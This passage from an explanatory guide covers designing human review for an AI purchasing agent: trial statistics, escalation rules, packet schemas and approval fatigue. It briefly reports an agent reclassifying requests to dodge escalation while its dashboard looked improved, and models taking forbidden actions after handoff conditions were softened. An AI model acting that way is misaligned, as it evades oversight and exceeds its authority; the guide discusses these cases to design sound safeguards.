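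Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this formula usually gives margins that are too narrow for small samples. It fails completely if a manager catches all 15 wrong recommendations she is shown, because it gives a margin of zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 80% to 100% for that manager. The choice of formula matters less for 42 out of 60, where the Wilson interval is 57% to 80%.

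#### Four managers are not sixty

A bigger problem is that the 60 judgments on wrong recommendations come from four people. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would over-rely in the second half of a session from the first half, so one trusting manager could account for most of the misses. The standard correction multiplies the margin by the square root of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of judgments per person. The ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how alike one person's judgments are, with 0 meaning no more alike than anyone else's. *A cluster-randomised controlled feasibility trial evaluating the Cognitive Occupation-Based programme* assumed 0.05 for patients who share a therapist. With 15 judgments per manager, that figure would widen the 12-point margin to 15. An ICC of 0.2 would widen it to 23.

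Nobody knows the right figure for these managers in advance. Mastrianni and colleagues found that differences between participants explained none of the variation in accuracy over all decisions, but trust in wrong recommendations may vary more from person to person. The managers also judge the same 15 wrong recommendations, so one confusing packet can cause four misses, and the correction doesn't account for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for related questions in tests of language models can more than triple the standard error.

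#### What the result means in use

The 90% isn't a forecast, because the trial has more wrong recommendations than the company expects. The managers were right on 174 of the 180 cases with a correct recommendation, or 96.7%. If the agent is wrong a tenth of the time, their accuracy would be

0.9 × 96.7% + 0.1 × 70% = 94%

A manager who accepts everything would get 90% of cases right, so the reviews prevent roughly ten mistakes a day in 240 cases. That estimate is probably optimistic, because people miss rare errors more often in real use than in a trial.

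The company's standard is 95%, and this trial isn't precise enough to show whether the packet meets it, because the margin of error on the 94% result is between 2 and 3 points before any correction for repeated judgments. The trial could easily reveal a larger problem, such as managers catching only 20 of the 60 wrong recommendations or taking three minutes to read the packet.

The test is much too small to rank similar packets. If managers saw 30 wrong recommendations with each of two versions, and caught 70% with one and 80% with the other, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 22 points. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculated that it needed 244 participants to detect a moderate effect across four conditions. Using more cases can partly make up for having few people, but it can take hundreds. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*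 (2026) planned for at least 640 cases, 160 for each of four readers, to show that a model performed similarly to people.

### Pass and stop rules

As with the accuracy standard, the team should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees a result. Medical researchers have to decide whether to go ahead after a small pilot trial, and many use a traffic-light system in which red means stop, amber means change something, and green means go. Lewis, Bromley and colleagues (2021), in *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs*, recommend judging each measure separately and letting the worst one decide. For the purchase trial, the rules might be (all thresholds invented):

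| Measure | Pass | Change and retest | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 90 seconds or less | Over 90 seconds, but all cases finished | Cases left after two hours |
| Accuracy, adjusted for an agent that is wrong 10% of the time | 95% or more | Between 90% and 95% | 90% or less |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 48 or more of 60 | 37 to 47 | 36 or fewer |

"Stop" means the company doesn't build an agent around this packet and goes back to the list of information or the decision itself.

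Each threshold needs a reason. If managers can't finish in two hours, the queue will grow every day. At 90% accuracy, they do no better than the agent alone. To reach 95%, they need to catch 48 of the 60 wrong recommendations, or 80%, if they do as well on the correct ones as they did here. If they catch only 60%, nearly ten wrong recommendations a day would get through, which the finance director has said is too many.

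The tables in Lewis and colleagues show that 60 independent judgments are enough to separate a true catch rate of 60% from one of 80%. The dividing line is 43 catches, which managers would reach less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 60% and at least 95% of the time if it were 80%. The result was 42, so the company can't rule out that its packet belongs in the bottom category. With an ICC of 0.05, the 60 judgments carry about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the dividing line rises to roughly 45.

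A good packet can also miss the pass mark. If the true rate is exactly 80%, managers will catch fewer than 48 nearly half the time. Lewis and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the amber zone, so that a result of 43 to 47 leads to small changes and one of 37 to 42 leads to large changes. Requiring a packet to pass several measures also lowers its chance of passing overall. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent measures, it has a 73% chance of passing them all.

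*Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* advises treating such thresholds as guidelines rather than strict rules, partly because small samples leave so much uncertainty. That seems right for a result that misses the threshold by one, if the team records why it made an exception and who agreed to it.

### What to change after a failure

When managers take too long, the team can start with the managers' notes on what they looked for and couldn't find. Adding a missing date may save more time than cutting three items nobody reads. If managers spend the time reading, the team can cut items that made no difference in the smaller round, or narrow the question. If the slow cases are all service contracts, those contracts need their own time budget. A shorter on-screen timer would improve the measured speed but probably make the decisions worse.

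The team can give the managers the cases they got wrong again, this time with the full file and no time limit. If the managers now decide correctly, the packet left something out or they had too little time, and the accuracy-time curve helps to tell which. If they still get the cases wrong, a better packet won't help, and someone else may need to make the decision. When all four managers miss the same case, the team should check its own answer first.

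Before concluding that managers are too trusting, the company needs to know how accurate they are without a recommendation. Its curve shows that in ninety seconds they correctly decide about 83% of cases involving vendors not on the preferred list. They got 70% right when the recommendation was wrong, which suggests that the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by up to 13 points, though the margin of error is nearly as large and the planted cases may have been harder than average.

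The simplest remedy is to remove the recommendation, keep the evidence, and see whether accuracy rises. Another is to show the recommendation only after the manager has answered. With timers running, Swaroop and colleagues found that people who saw the recommendation after answering agreed with 42% of the wrong or second-best ones, compared with 56% for people who saw it at once. But those who answered first took 56 seconds per puzzle instead of 39. If purchases also took 17 seconds longer, the managers' average would rise from 90 seconds to 107. They would then be working at nearly 90% of capacity, and the average wait for a case would rise from 4.5 minutes to about 15. The managers would have time to do this for the borderline cases, but hardly for all 240.

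If the team changes the packet, it has to test the new version on new cases, because it fitted the changes to the old ones. The company should set aside a second batch of 60 closed cases before the first trial begins. If the packet fails again, the company probably has to send the managers fewer cases or find more people to decide them.

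## Building the data pipeline, prompts and model to fill the packet

If the managers pass the next trial with a revised packet, the agent will have to produce packets like it from live systems, 240 times a day. A colleague wrote the trial packets by hand from old files. The team now has to decide where the content of each field will come from. Usually a database and some ordinary code can supply it, so the language model has less to do than one might expect.

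### A schema for the purchase packet

A *schema* lists the fields that a message must contain and the type of value each can hold, such as a date or an amount of money. Software can use the schema to reject a faulty packet before a manager sees it. In *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, Amazon's cloud business AWS calls a handoff "a data contract before it is a workflow step" and recommends numbering the schema's versions so that the receiving side can refuse a malformed handoff.

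A short schema for the chairs might look like this (invented):

| Field | Type | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| `question` | One of the company's approved questions | Copied from the list of decisions |
| `default_action` | Lapse, hold or order | Copied from the list of decisions |
| `alternative` | Supplier, price, delivery date | Copied from the preferred suppliers' price lists |
| `requester_note` | Text, word for word | Copied from the request form |
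| `answer_by` | Clock time | Computed: expiry of the quote minus 30 minutes |
| `reason` | No authority, missing fact or likely error | Computed by the escalation rule |
| `checks` | For each required check: passed, failed or not done | Computed from the policy table and the records |
| `late_orders` | Number late, number of orders, days late | Computed from the warehouse log |
| `quote_terms` | Expiry, delivery date, return charge | Read from the quote by a model |
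| `unusual` | Up to 30 words, or empty | Written by a model |

Every fact in the packet has a source, the date it was true, and a status: found, missing, out of date or in conflict with another source. A label shows whether the fact is a record, a promise or somebody's claim.

The sorting matters because the fields go wrong in different ways. A copied field is as accurate as the system it came from. A mistake in a computed field affects every packet, but a programmer can find it and fix it once. A model can unpredictably misread one quote in fifty. So it makes sense to give the model only what ordinary code can't do, which here is reading the vendor's quote and emails.

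Code can check some of that work too. If the model has to copy the line where it found the expiry date, the software can confirm that the line appears in the quote. This will catch an invented date, but not a real date from the wrong line, such as the day the vendor wrote the quote. That error would also carry over into `answer_by`, which depends on the expiry date.

### Getting the right data, and recent data

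The delivery record is in the warehouse's system, and the reason the vendor left the preferred list is in the purchasing system. To combine them, the software has to match the vendor across the two systems, which programmers call a *join*. In TinyFish's invented interview, Oduya finds that two of the systems his agent uses classify vendors with inconsistent codes.

A bad match could give the manager another firm's delivery record. A failed match is harder to notice, because the late-order count is zero when no records are found, which looks like good news. The schema includes the total number of orders as well as the number late, so "0 late out of 0" shows her that no orders were found. The team should match vendors on something stable, such as a tax number, and have the software report "no match" instead of choosing the most similar name.

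#### The stale policy table

In the first week of live use, Oduya's agent applied the previous year's travel limits because nobody had synced the policy table. Its approvals looked plausible, so nobody noticed for three days. His team then found four more faults of the same kind and spent its first three months cleaning up data instead of improving the model.

The software needs to record both when it last copied each table and the period for which the policy is valid. The copy date alone isn't enough because last night's copy could have come from a file that still held last year's limits, and the table would appear to be one day old. If today falls outside the valid period, the policy check becomes "not done", and the agent can't use it to approve anything.

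Every morning, the team could also run a made-up request whose right answer changed with the new policy. If the hotel limit has dropped from $500 to $400, an approval of a $450 hotel would show within a day that the old table was still in use.

#### Facts that age while the packet waits

The agent builds the packet for the chairs at 1 pm and the manager reads it at 3:50 pm. By then, a stock figure that was good for an hour has expired. The software should fetch the fast-changing facts again when she opens the case, and once more before it places an order. For each fact, the team has to set an age limit and decide what she sees when the source fails (limits and messages invented):

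| Fact | Oldest acceptable version | What the manager sees otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limits | Valid on today's date | "Policy not checked. The table covers last year only." |
| Preferred supplier's price and stock | 1 hour | "Price was $2,900 yesterday. Current stock unknown." |
| Late orders | 1 day | "No delivery record found for this vendor." |
| Date the office needs the chairs | Confirmed for this request | "The employee gave no date. Asked at 12:45 pm, no reply yet." |

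Yesterday's price is still useful if she can see its date. But showing last year's policy result is worse than showing none, because "passed" would look final, so the software should remove it.

#### Salesforce's pre-assembled cases

The software company Salesforce has built something similar for the engineers who investigate its customers' technical problems. Foss, Nassi and Nordell write in *How AI Tools Cut Customer Escalation Time* that engineers often spent entire days collecting logs before they could start on a problem. Because the engineers tended to collect the same data for each product area, the company automated the collection by type of problem. Engineers now find the logs already collected when they open a case, which the team calls a "ready to work state".

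Foss and colleagues say that preparation that once took days now takes minutes. This is a company's account of its own project, and it has no figures on whether the engineers' decisions improved. They acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of any one measure because several automation projects ran at once. Their most precise result, a fall from 48 hours to under ten minutes for one kind of request, applies when software makes the decision itself, so it isn't evidence about preparing cases for people.

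### Combining records with what people say

Some of the information the manager needs isn't in any database. Only the employee knows when the new staff start, and he may have the date wrong. The software has to combine accurate but incomplete records with the employee's fuller but less reliable account.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. Thirteen students played a game on a map resembling a hospital floor, where they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients. They had ten minutes, with a memory task halfway through to distract them, and then five minutes to write a note for whoever would take over. The game's log recorded where they went and what they picked up or delivered, but not what the patients told them.

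In the structured method, software turned the log and the note into short typed facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1", with a language model helping to interpret the note. The software marked each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict. It also dropped outdated facts, such as a patient's need for a medicine that the player had since delivered. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then wrote a report from the remaining facts. In the direct method, the same model wrote the report in one step from the raw log and the note.

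The researchers compared each report with the true state of the game. They estimated how much searching it would save the next player and how much harm its false statements would do. The two methods saved similar amounts of searching, but the median harm from false statements was 46 units with the structured method and 180 with the direct one. The students' own notes scored 136. By this measure, the direct summaries were less truthful than the notes they summarized, because the model kept the students' mistakes and added more.

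The structured method's advantage disappeared when Bishop and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6-terra, a newer model that reasons before it answers. With that model, the direct method saved as much searching as any other and added no extra false statements. On this task, the structured method brought GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker model, close to the results GPT-5.6-terra achieved with the direct method.

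The study used only thirteen game states, and nobody took over a game using any of the reports, so it estimated the reports' usefulness without measuring it. The log was also always correct, unlike Oduya's policy table.

The best remaining reason for structure is that people can check it. If the manager asks where a delivery date came from, the software can show her. Copying a price with code is also cheaper than having a model repeat it. A purchase packet should show its sources, which the reports in the experiment left out even though the software had recorded them.

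About 35% of the clauses in the students' notes were advice, such as which rooms to check first. Logs don't contain this advice, and the structured method lost most of it. Bishop and colleagues suggest passing such remarks on word for word and marking them as unverified. `requester_note` is for these remarks. For example, the employee might write that the last cheap chairs broke within a year.

### The prompt, the tools and the pause

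Once the schema exists, the prompt is mostly a restatement of it. An invented version might read:

> Fill in the fields marked "model" from the documents attached to this request. For each value, copy the line where you found it. If the documents don't contain a value, set its status to "missing". Don't estimate it or take it from another request. Under "unusual", mention anything in the vendor's messages that could affect this order and has no field of its own. Don't recommend a decision. When every field has a value or a status, submit the packet and stop.

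The agent also needs a read-only tool for each source, such as one that returns a vendor's delivery record with its date. Another tool submits the packet, but only if the packet includes every required check. The agent has no tool for placing orders, because separate software does that after an approval is on record.

If the agent has to look up the same things for every vendor not on the preferred list, ordinary code can do the lookups in a fixed order, leaving only a single request to a model. Most of the production agents in the interviews by Pan and colleagues likewise follow a workflow that people laid out in advance.

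After submitting the packet, the agent may wait for hours. If the program keeps running during that time, a server restart will lose the case. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes one arrangement in which the workflow issues a token, a code that identifies the paused run, and then stops. The approval screen returns the token with the manager's answer, and the workflow resumes where it stopped. AWS recommends saving the full context of the decision before notifying anyone. It also recommends setting a time limit, after which the case goes to a second reviewer or the workflow takes a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. Blocking is a suitable fallback for the chairs but not for the fire insurance, which runs out at midnight.

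When the workflow resumes, the software should compare the vendor's current terms with the ones the manager approved. If the vendor has changed the quote since 1 pm, she approved an offer that no longer exists, and the software should send her the new terms for another decision. It should also accept only one answer. Otherwise, if she and her deputy both approve, the company may buy the chairs twice.

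### Conditions that lose their force

The manager might answer, "Yes, if the vendor confirms it has the chairs." The software that places the order has to treat that condition as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* that conditions can easily turn into suggestions when one agent writes a handoff for another.

The study used invented office tasks in which something had to happen before an action, such as a security review before sharing a file. One model identified the obstacle, a second wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. The first model identified the obstacle correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment.

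When the handoff stated the obstacle directly, the third model never took a forbidden action. When the second model's handoff left the missing approval for someone later in the process to resolve, the obstacle was weakened in 77% of handoffs, and the third model took a forbidden action in 61% of runs. Repeated summarizing weakened the obstacle in 97% of handoffs and led to forbidden actions in 32% of runs. A weakened handoff could still mention the missing approval, but as a formality that shouldn't delay the work.

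Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 handoffs by adding that the action must not go ahead yet, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85% of runs to none. In a separate comparison, adding only the instruction to stop reduced them from 81% to none, while adding only the unmet requirement left them at 73%. "Do not order until the vendor confirms stock" is therefore much stronger protection than "stock not confirmed".

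These percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail. The researchers designed most of the handoffs to put pressure on the condition, and they told the third model that a mere caveat need not stop it. The results also depended heavily on the model. Across all the handoffs in the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DS-V4-Pro did in 58% of runs when it reasoned first. All the receivers were models, and a manager might be more suspicious or more rushed.

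Telling the third model to check for authorization before acting also worked, and it cut forbidden actions to 2%. But the handoffs themselves were as defective as before, so anyone else who relied on them would inherit the problem. The company can use both protections. The record of the manager's answer needs fields for the four facts (details invented):

- Status: on hold, do not order.
- Required first: the vendor's written confirmation of stock.
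- Who can release it: the purchasing officer.
- Meanwhile: ask the vendor to extend the quote.

The ordering software then checks the status itself and doesn't rely on a model's summary of what she wrote.

### Choosing the model

By this point, the model only has to read the terms of a quote and flag anything odd in the vendor's messages. The team can test candidate models on closed cases. An average score over all fields would be misleading, because a wrong delivery date could reverse the decision on the chairs, unlike a clumsy sentence. The team should set its standard for the fields that change decisions.

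It should also count wrong values separately from missing ones, since the manager can ask about a missing date but will probably believe a wrong one. Bishop and colleagues weighted false information three times as heavily as missing information in one of their summary scores. They chose that weight by hand, and a company would have to choose its own.

Suppose a model reads each of the three quote terms correctly 98% of the time (an invented figure). If the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 94% of packets, and about 14 of the day's 240 packets contain a mistake. The trial used handwritten packets, so the team should repeat part of it with packets the chosen model has filled.

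The model also has to finish well within the response window. Ten seconds or two minutes makes little difference for the chairs, because the manager won't look until 3:50 pm, but it matters a great deal to a customer waiting in a chat. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, used a language model to decide when Fin should hand over to a person, then replaced it with a smaller one trained for that purpose. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) reports that the new model saves half a second and gave Intercom more control over the thresholds. By the company's own count, it chose correctly between escalating, offering to escalate and carrying on in 97.4% of test cases.

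#### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

The hardest requirement is a usable estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong in a particular case. The simplest approach would be to let the model decide when to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on this. Each model predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. It also saw a hint about how accurate a simple rule was for that kind of case.

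The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. A company that swapped one for the other would see a very different number of escalations, even if its own view of when to escalate hadn't changed.

Without the hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. Because an average can hide errors like these, the company has to check error estimates for each type of purchase separately.

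Telling a model what mistakes cost didn't always help. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%. The share reached 79% when the model also reasoned at length first. They then trained the same model to calculate the expected cost step by step, and it made almost every choice correctly when a hint gave it the accuracy. Without the hint, its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

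Ordinary code can do the calculation. Finding the error rate is harder, but the company can estimate it by counting the agent's mistakes on closed cases, grouped by type of purchase and by the model's stated confidence. Newer and larger models may estimate their own accuracy better than these eight did, but the company would need to check that too.

### The escalation rule

Some cases go to a person no matter how reliable the agent is. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a case goes to a person if the chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above the agent's spending limit.

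The software that applies such a rule must not depend on anything the agent can change. For two weeks, Oduya's agent reclassified requests to avoid escalation, and the falling escalation rate looked like an improvement on the dashboard. AWS recommends classifying risk with fixed rules, because text in a request could manipulate a language model that reads it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent with a similar division, in which routing signals suggest a handoff and a fixed policy determines whether it happens.

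For the remaining cases, the company can compare what a review is worth with what it costs. It should escalate when

error probability × loss × share of errors caught > cost of the person's time

Suppose a wrong purchase costs $400, the managers catch 70% of the agent's errors, as in the first trial, and their time costs $80 an hour (all invented). A 90-second review costs $2, and an eight-minute review costs $10.67. The break-even error probability is the cost of the time divided by $280, which is the loss multiplied by the share caught:

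- at 90 seconds, 2 ÷ 280 = 0.7%
- at eight minutes, 10.67 ÷ 280 = 3.8%

A quicker review is thus worth having even when the agent is more reliable. So a better packet may make more cases worth escalating and use up some of the time it saves.

Two published versions of the rule in effect assume that the person is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compare the cost of an error only with the cost of labor. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, counts every escalated error as caught and calculates the cost of review as time multiplied by an hourly rate. At 90 seconds, assuming the person is always right would lower the company's break-even from 0.7% to 0.5%.

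#### What the rule leaves out

The biggest omission is that people also overturn correct recommendations. In the trial, the managers got 6 of the 180 cases with a correct recommendation wrong, or 3.3%. If each such mistake also costs $400, reviewing a sound case loses $13.33 on average, far more than the $2 of time. With *p* as the error probability, the company should then escalate a 90-second case only if

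*p* × 0.7 × $400 − (1 − *p*) × 0.033 × $400 > $2

The break-even rises from 0.7% to 5.2%. The formula in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a similar figure, though it describes one language-model agent escalating to another. After finishing its own work, an agent escalates if its chance of being right is below the receiver's reliability minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the loss. For a manager who is right 95% of the time, that threshold is 95% − 2 ÷ 400 = 94.5%, so she should get cases with an error probability above 5.5%.

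The share of errors that reviewers catch also varies. If an out-of-date table makes the packet wrongly report that a purchase passed the policy check, the manager has almost no way to notice. Reviewing that case is worth very little, however likely the error is, and the company would do better to fix the table.

The rule also leaves out the cost of waiting, which for the chairs could be the whole quote. It doesn't account for losses that are hard to price or for laws that require a person to decide. It also requires an error probability, which may be hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the agent is wrong in fewer than 0.7% of cases of one type, the company would need about 420 randomly sampled closed cases with no mistakes. For 5.2%, it would need 56.

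### When more cases qualify than people can review

The rule treats an hour of a manager's time as something the company can always buy for $80. But the four managers have six planned hours a day between them, and an agent that is wrong in a tenth of cases could easily produce more cases above the break-even than they can take. The company then has to rank cases by what a minute of review saves (figures invented, leaving out correct recommendations that managers overturn):

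| Case | Error probability | Loss | Share caught | Minutes | Saving per case | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard from a known vendor | 1% | $90 | 70% | 0.5 | $0.63 | $1.26 |
| Chairs from a vendor off the list | 10% | $400 | 70% | 1.5 | $28.00 | $18.67 |
| Service contract | 20% | $2,000 | 30% | 8 | $120.00 | $15.00 |

The contract has by far the largest expected loss, but a minute of review saves slightly more on the chairs than on the contract. The company works down the ranking until the minutes run out. If the last case reviewed saves $10 a minute, a minute is worth $10 that day, although the company pays only $1.33 for it.

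Ranking works only if the agent's error estimates differ between cases. The two invented agents each judged 90 of 100 vendors correctly. Suppose the managers can review only 20 of the vendors and catch 70% of the mistakes among those they review. If one agent reports 90% confidence for every vendor, the managers have to choose at random and will find 1.4 of its ten mistakes on average. If the other reports 62% confidence for 20 vendors and 97% for the rest, they can review those 20 and find about 5.3.

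Researchers call the general problem *learning to defer*, which means training software to decide which cases a machine should handle and which should go to people. An older method, dating to Chow's work in 1970, sends people the cases in which the model is least confident. Learning to defer also estimates whether the person would do better than the model.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on how many cases each person can take. One model makes a decision on each case, another predicts whether each reviewer would get it right, and a program then assigns cases to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. Without these limits, a system would send every case to one manager if she were better than everyone else at everything. In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine reviewers,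 the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The reviewers were simulated because large sets of real decisions by several people are scarce and expensive to collect.

Alves and colleagues also warn against training the model to specialize in the cases it will keep. When reviewers are away, such a model would have to decide the cases it is worst at.

Most of these methods assume that people are equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks how many cases a person has handled and gives the AI more of the work as the person tires. The method beat earlier ones in simulations, but those simulations shared its assumption that accuracy rises briefly and then falls with workload. A manager with 60 cases before lunch probably tires too, but the company would have to compare her accuracy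 early and late in the session to find out how fast.

A new team has no such history. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes learning how good each decision-maker is while assigning the work, within a long-run limit on each one's workload. A company with four managers can start with the ranking above. If it records who decided each case and whether the decision was right, it will have the data for these methods later.

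### What to revise after the first runs

The objection that nobody knows which cases an agent will escalate until a model exists applies under $500, where the agent decides alone unless an error is likely. The team needs error estimates from a real model to know how many of those cases people will get and what they will look like. Between $500 and $5,000, the spending rule determines which cases the agent escalates, so the team can identify them before it has a model.

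The team should therefore use the first runs to test its plan again. It can run the agent on a few hundred recent closed requests, without letting it buy anything, and compare the escalations with the ones it planned for. It should revise the expected number of cases first, and the time budget with it. Some escalations will fit none of the questions on the company's list of decisions, and some fields will be "missing" so often that the team needs another source for them.

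The cases will also be harder than those in the trial. If the agent escalates only the 20 vendors it is 62% confident about, it will be wrong about 38% of them, compared with 25% of the recommendations in the trial. Managers may need longer for these cases and catch a different share of the errors, so the team has to measure both again and update the escalation rule with the new figures.

Salesforce's team studied the cases that were escalated to its engineers. Foss and colleagues report that customer support should have resolved 33% of them, 25% were bugs that customers found before the company's testing did, and 42% were complex problems with connecting systems. One packet could hardly suit all three groups, and the cases that support should have resolved needed better routing more than a better packet.

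Other parts of the design should stay the same after the first runs because they don't depend on the model. These include who may approve a vendor that isn't on the list, when the quote expires and how old a price may be. If the first runs show that one of these is wrong, the team made the mistake earlier.

If the team changes the model later, it has to repeat the test but doesn't have to reread every case. Yarullin describes how Intercom found unusual cases by examining the conversations in which its old and new models differed on whether to escalate. Suppose two models make the same choice on 380 of 400 requests under $500. A manager can review the other 20 in half an hour, and those are the only ones in which the new model would change who decides. She should also check a sample of the 380, because two models that use the same out-of-date table can make the same mistake.

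## Checking the handoff in use

The first runs used closed requests, so the team could compare every decision with a known answer. With live purchases, nobody knows the right answer when the manager decides, and it may not emerge for months. The software records how long she took and what she clicked, but that record can look much the same whether she reads every packet or none.

### Six measures and what each can hide

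| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time by type of case | Median time from opening the packet to answering | Whether she was reading. A packet left open over lunch looks like a long review. |
| Agreement | Share of recommendations she accepts | Whether the recommendations were right |
| Wrong recommendations caught | Share of recommendations known to be wrong that she rejects | How many good recommendations she also rejects |
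| Later reversals | Share of purchases that the company cancels or returns within 90 days | Mistakes that nobody notices, and good purchases she refused |
| Requests for more information | Share of cases in which she opens the full record or asks someone a question | Whether the cause is a careful manager or a poor packet |
| Unanswered cases | Share of cases that end in the default action | Cases she approved unread to beat the deadline |

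Agreement means little without the agent's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the two in its list of conditions for effective review.

An operator who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing its output. If the agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the manager accepts 99% of its recommendations, she catches at most a tenth of its errors. If managers were as accurate as they were in the trial before launch, they would accept about 90% of recommendations.

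Activity and confidence are also poor signs of good review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

### Two dashboards with the same average

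Suppose two of the company's managers each decide 3,600 cases in a quarter, all with recommendations, and both average ninety seconds (all figures invented).

| Measure | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 90 s | 90 s |
| Median time per case | 60 s | 10 s |
| Average for repeat orders | 50 s | 90 s |
| Average for vendors off the preferred list | 150 s | 90 s |
| Recommendations accepted | 90% | 99% |
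| Known wrong recommendations caught | 43 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Purchases reversed within 90 days | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Requests for more information | 6% | 0.2% |
| Unanswered cases | 4% | 0% |

Manager B approves 95% of her cases after about ten seconds. She leaves the other 5% open for 27 minutes each while she does something else, which brings her average up to ninety seconds. Manager A reads the packets and spends three times as long on a doubtful vendor as on a repeat order.

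A company that tracked only average time, questions and unanswered cases would prefer Manager B. The managers' reversals differ by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The median and the times by type of case are the easiest warning signs to get, since the software already has them. But a manager could read slowly and still miss everything, so the company also needs the 60 cases with known answers.

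### Habitual approval in coding agents

The most detailed figures on how people approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code. In manual mode, it shows a *permission prompt* before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user approves or refuses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accept 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't describe the sample behind either figure, so the two figures don't establish that approval has risen.

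A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some may reject a plan just because they want something different, but they have to read it to know that.

Anthropic also tested attention directly. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

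This is strong evidence that people can miss an obvious danger when they approve one prompt after another. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. The testers who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from the others in ways that explain part of the decline.

Anthropic published the result to support a product decision. In *auto mode*, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) checks commands in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. Anthropic says that auto mode isn't a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

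#### Approval and interruption with experience

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

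Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the person caught a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing context or corrections, while in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with the agent from the start.

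Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading. Of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, mostly because users had turned on automatic approval, but in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

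A company should be wary of treating a long run of approvals as permission to automate. If managers have approved 500 orders from a vendor without reading them, those approvals provide no evidence about the vendor.

### Why people miss rare errors

People can miss mistakes because of fatigue, but also because mistakes are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people find a target less reliably when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where *prevalence* is the share of cases that contain a target.

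Other researchers have found the effect in searches of medical images and searches for driving hazards. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

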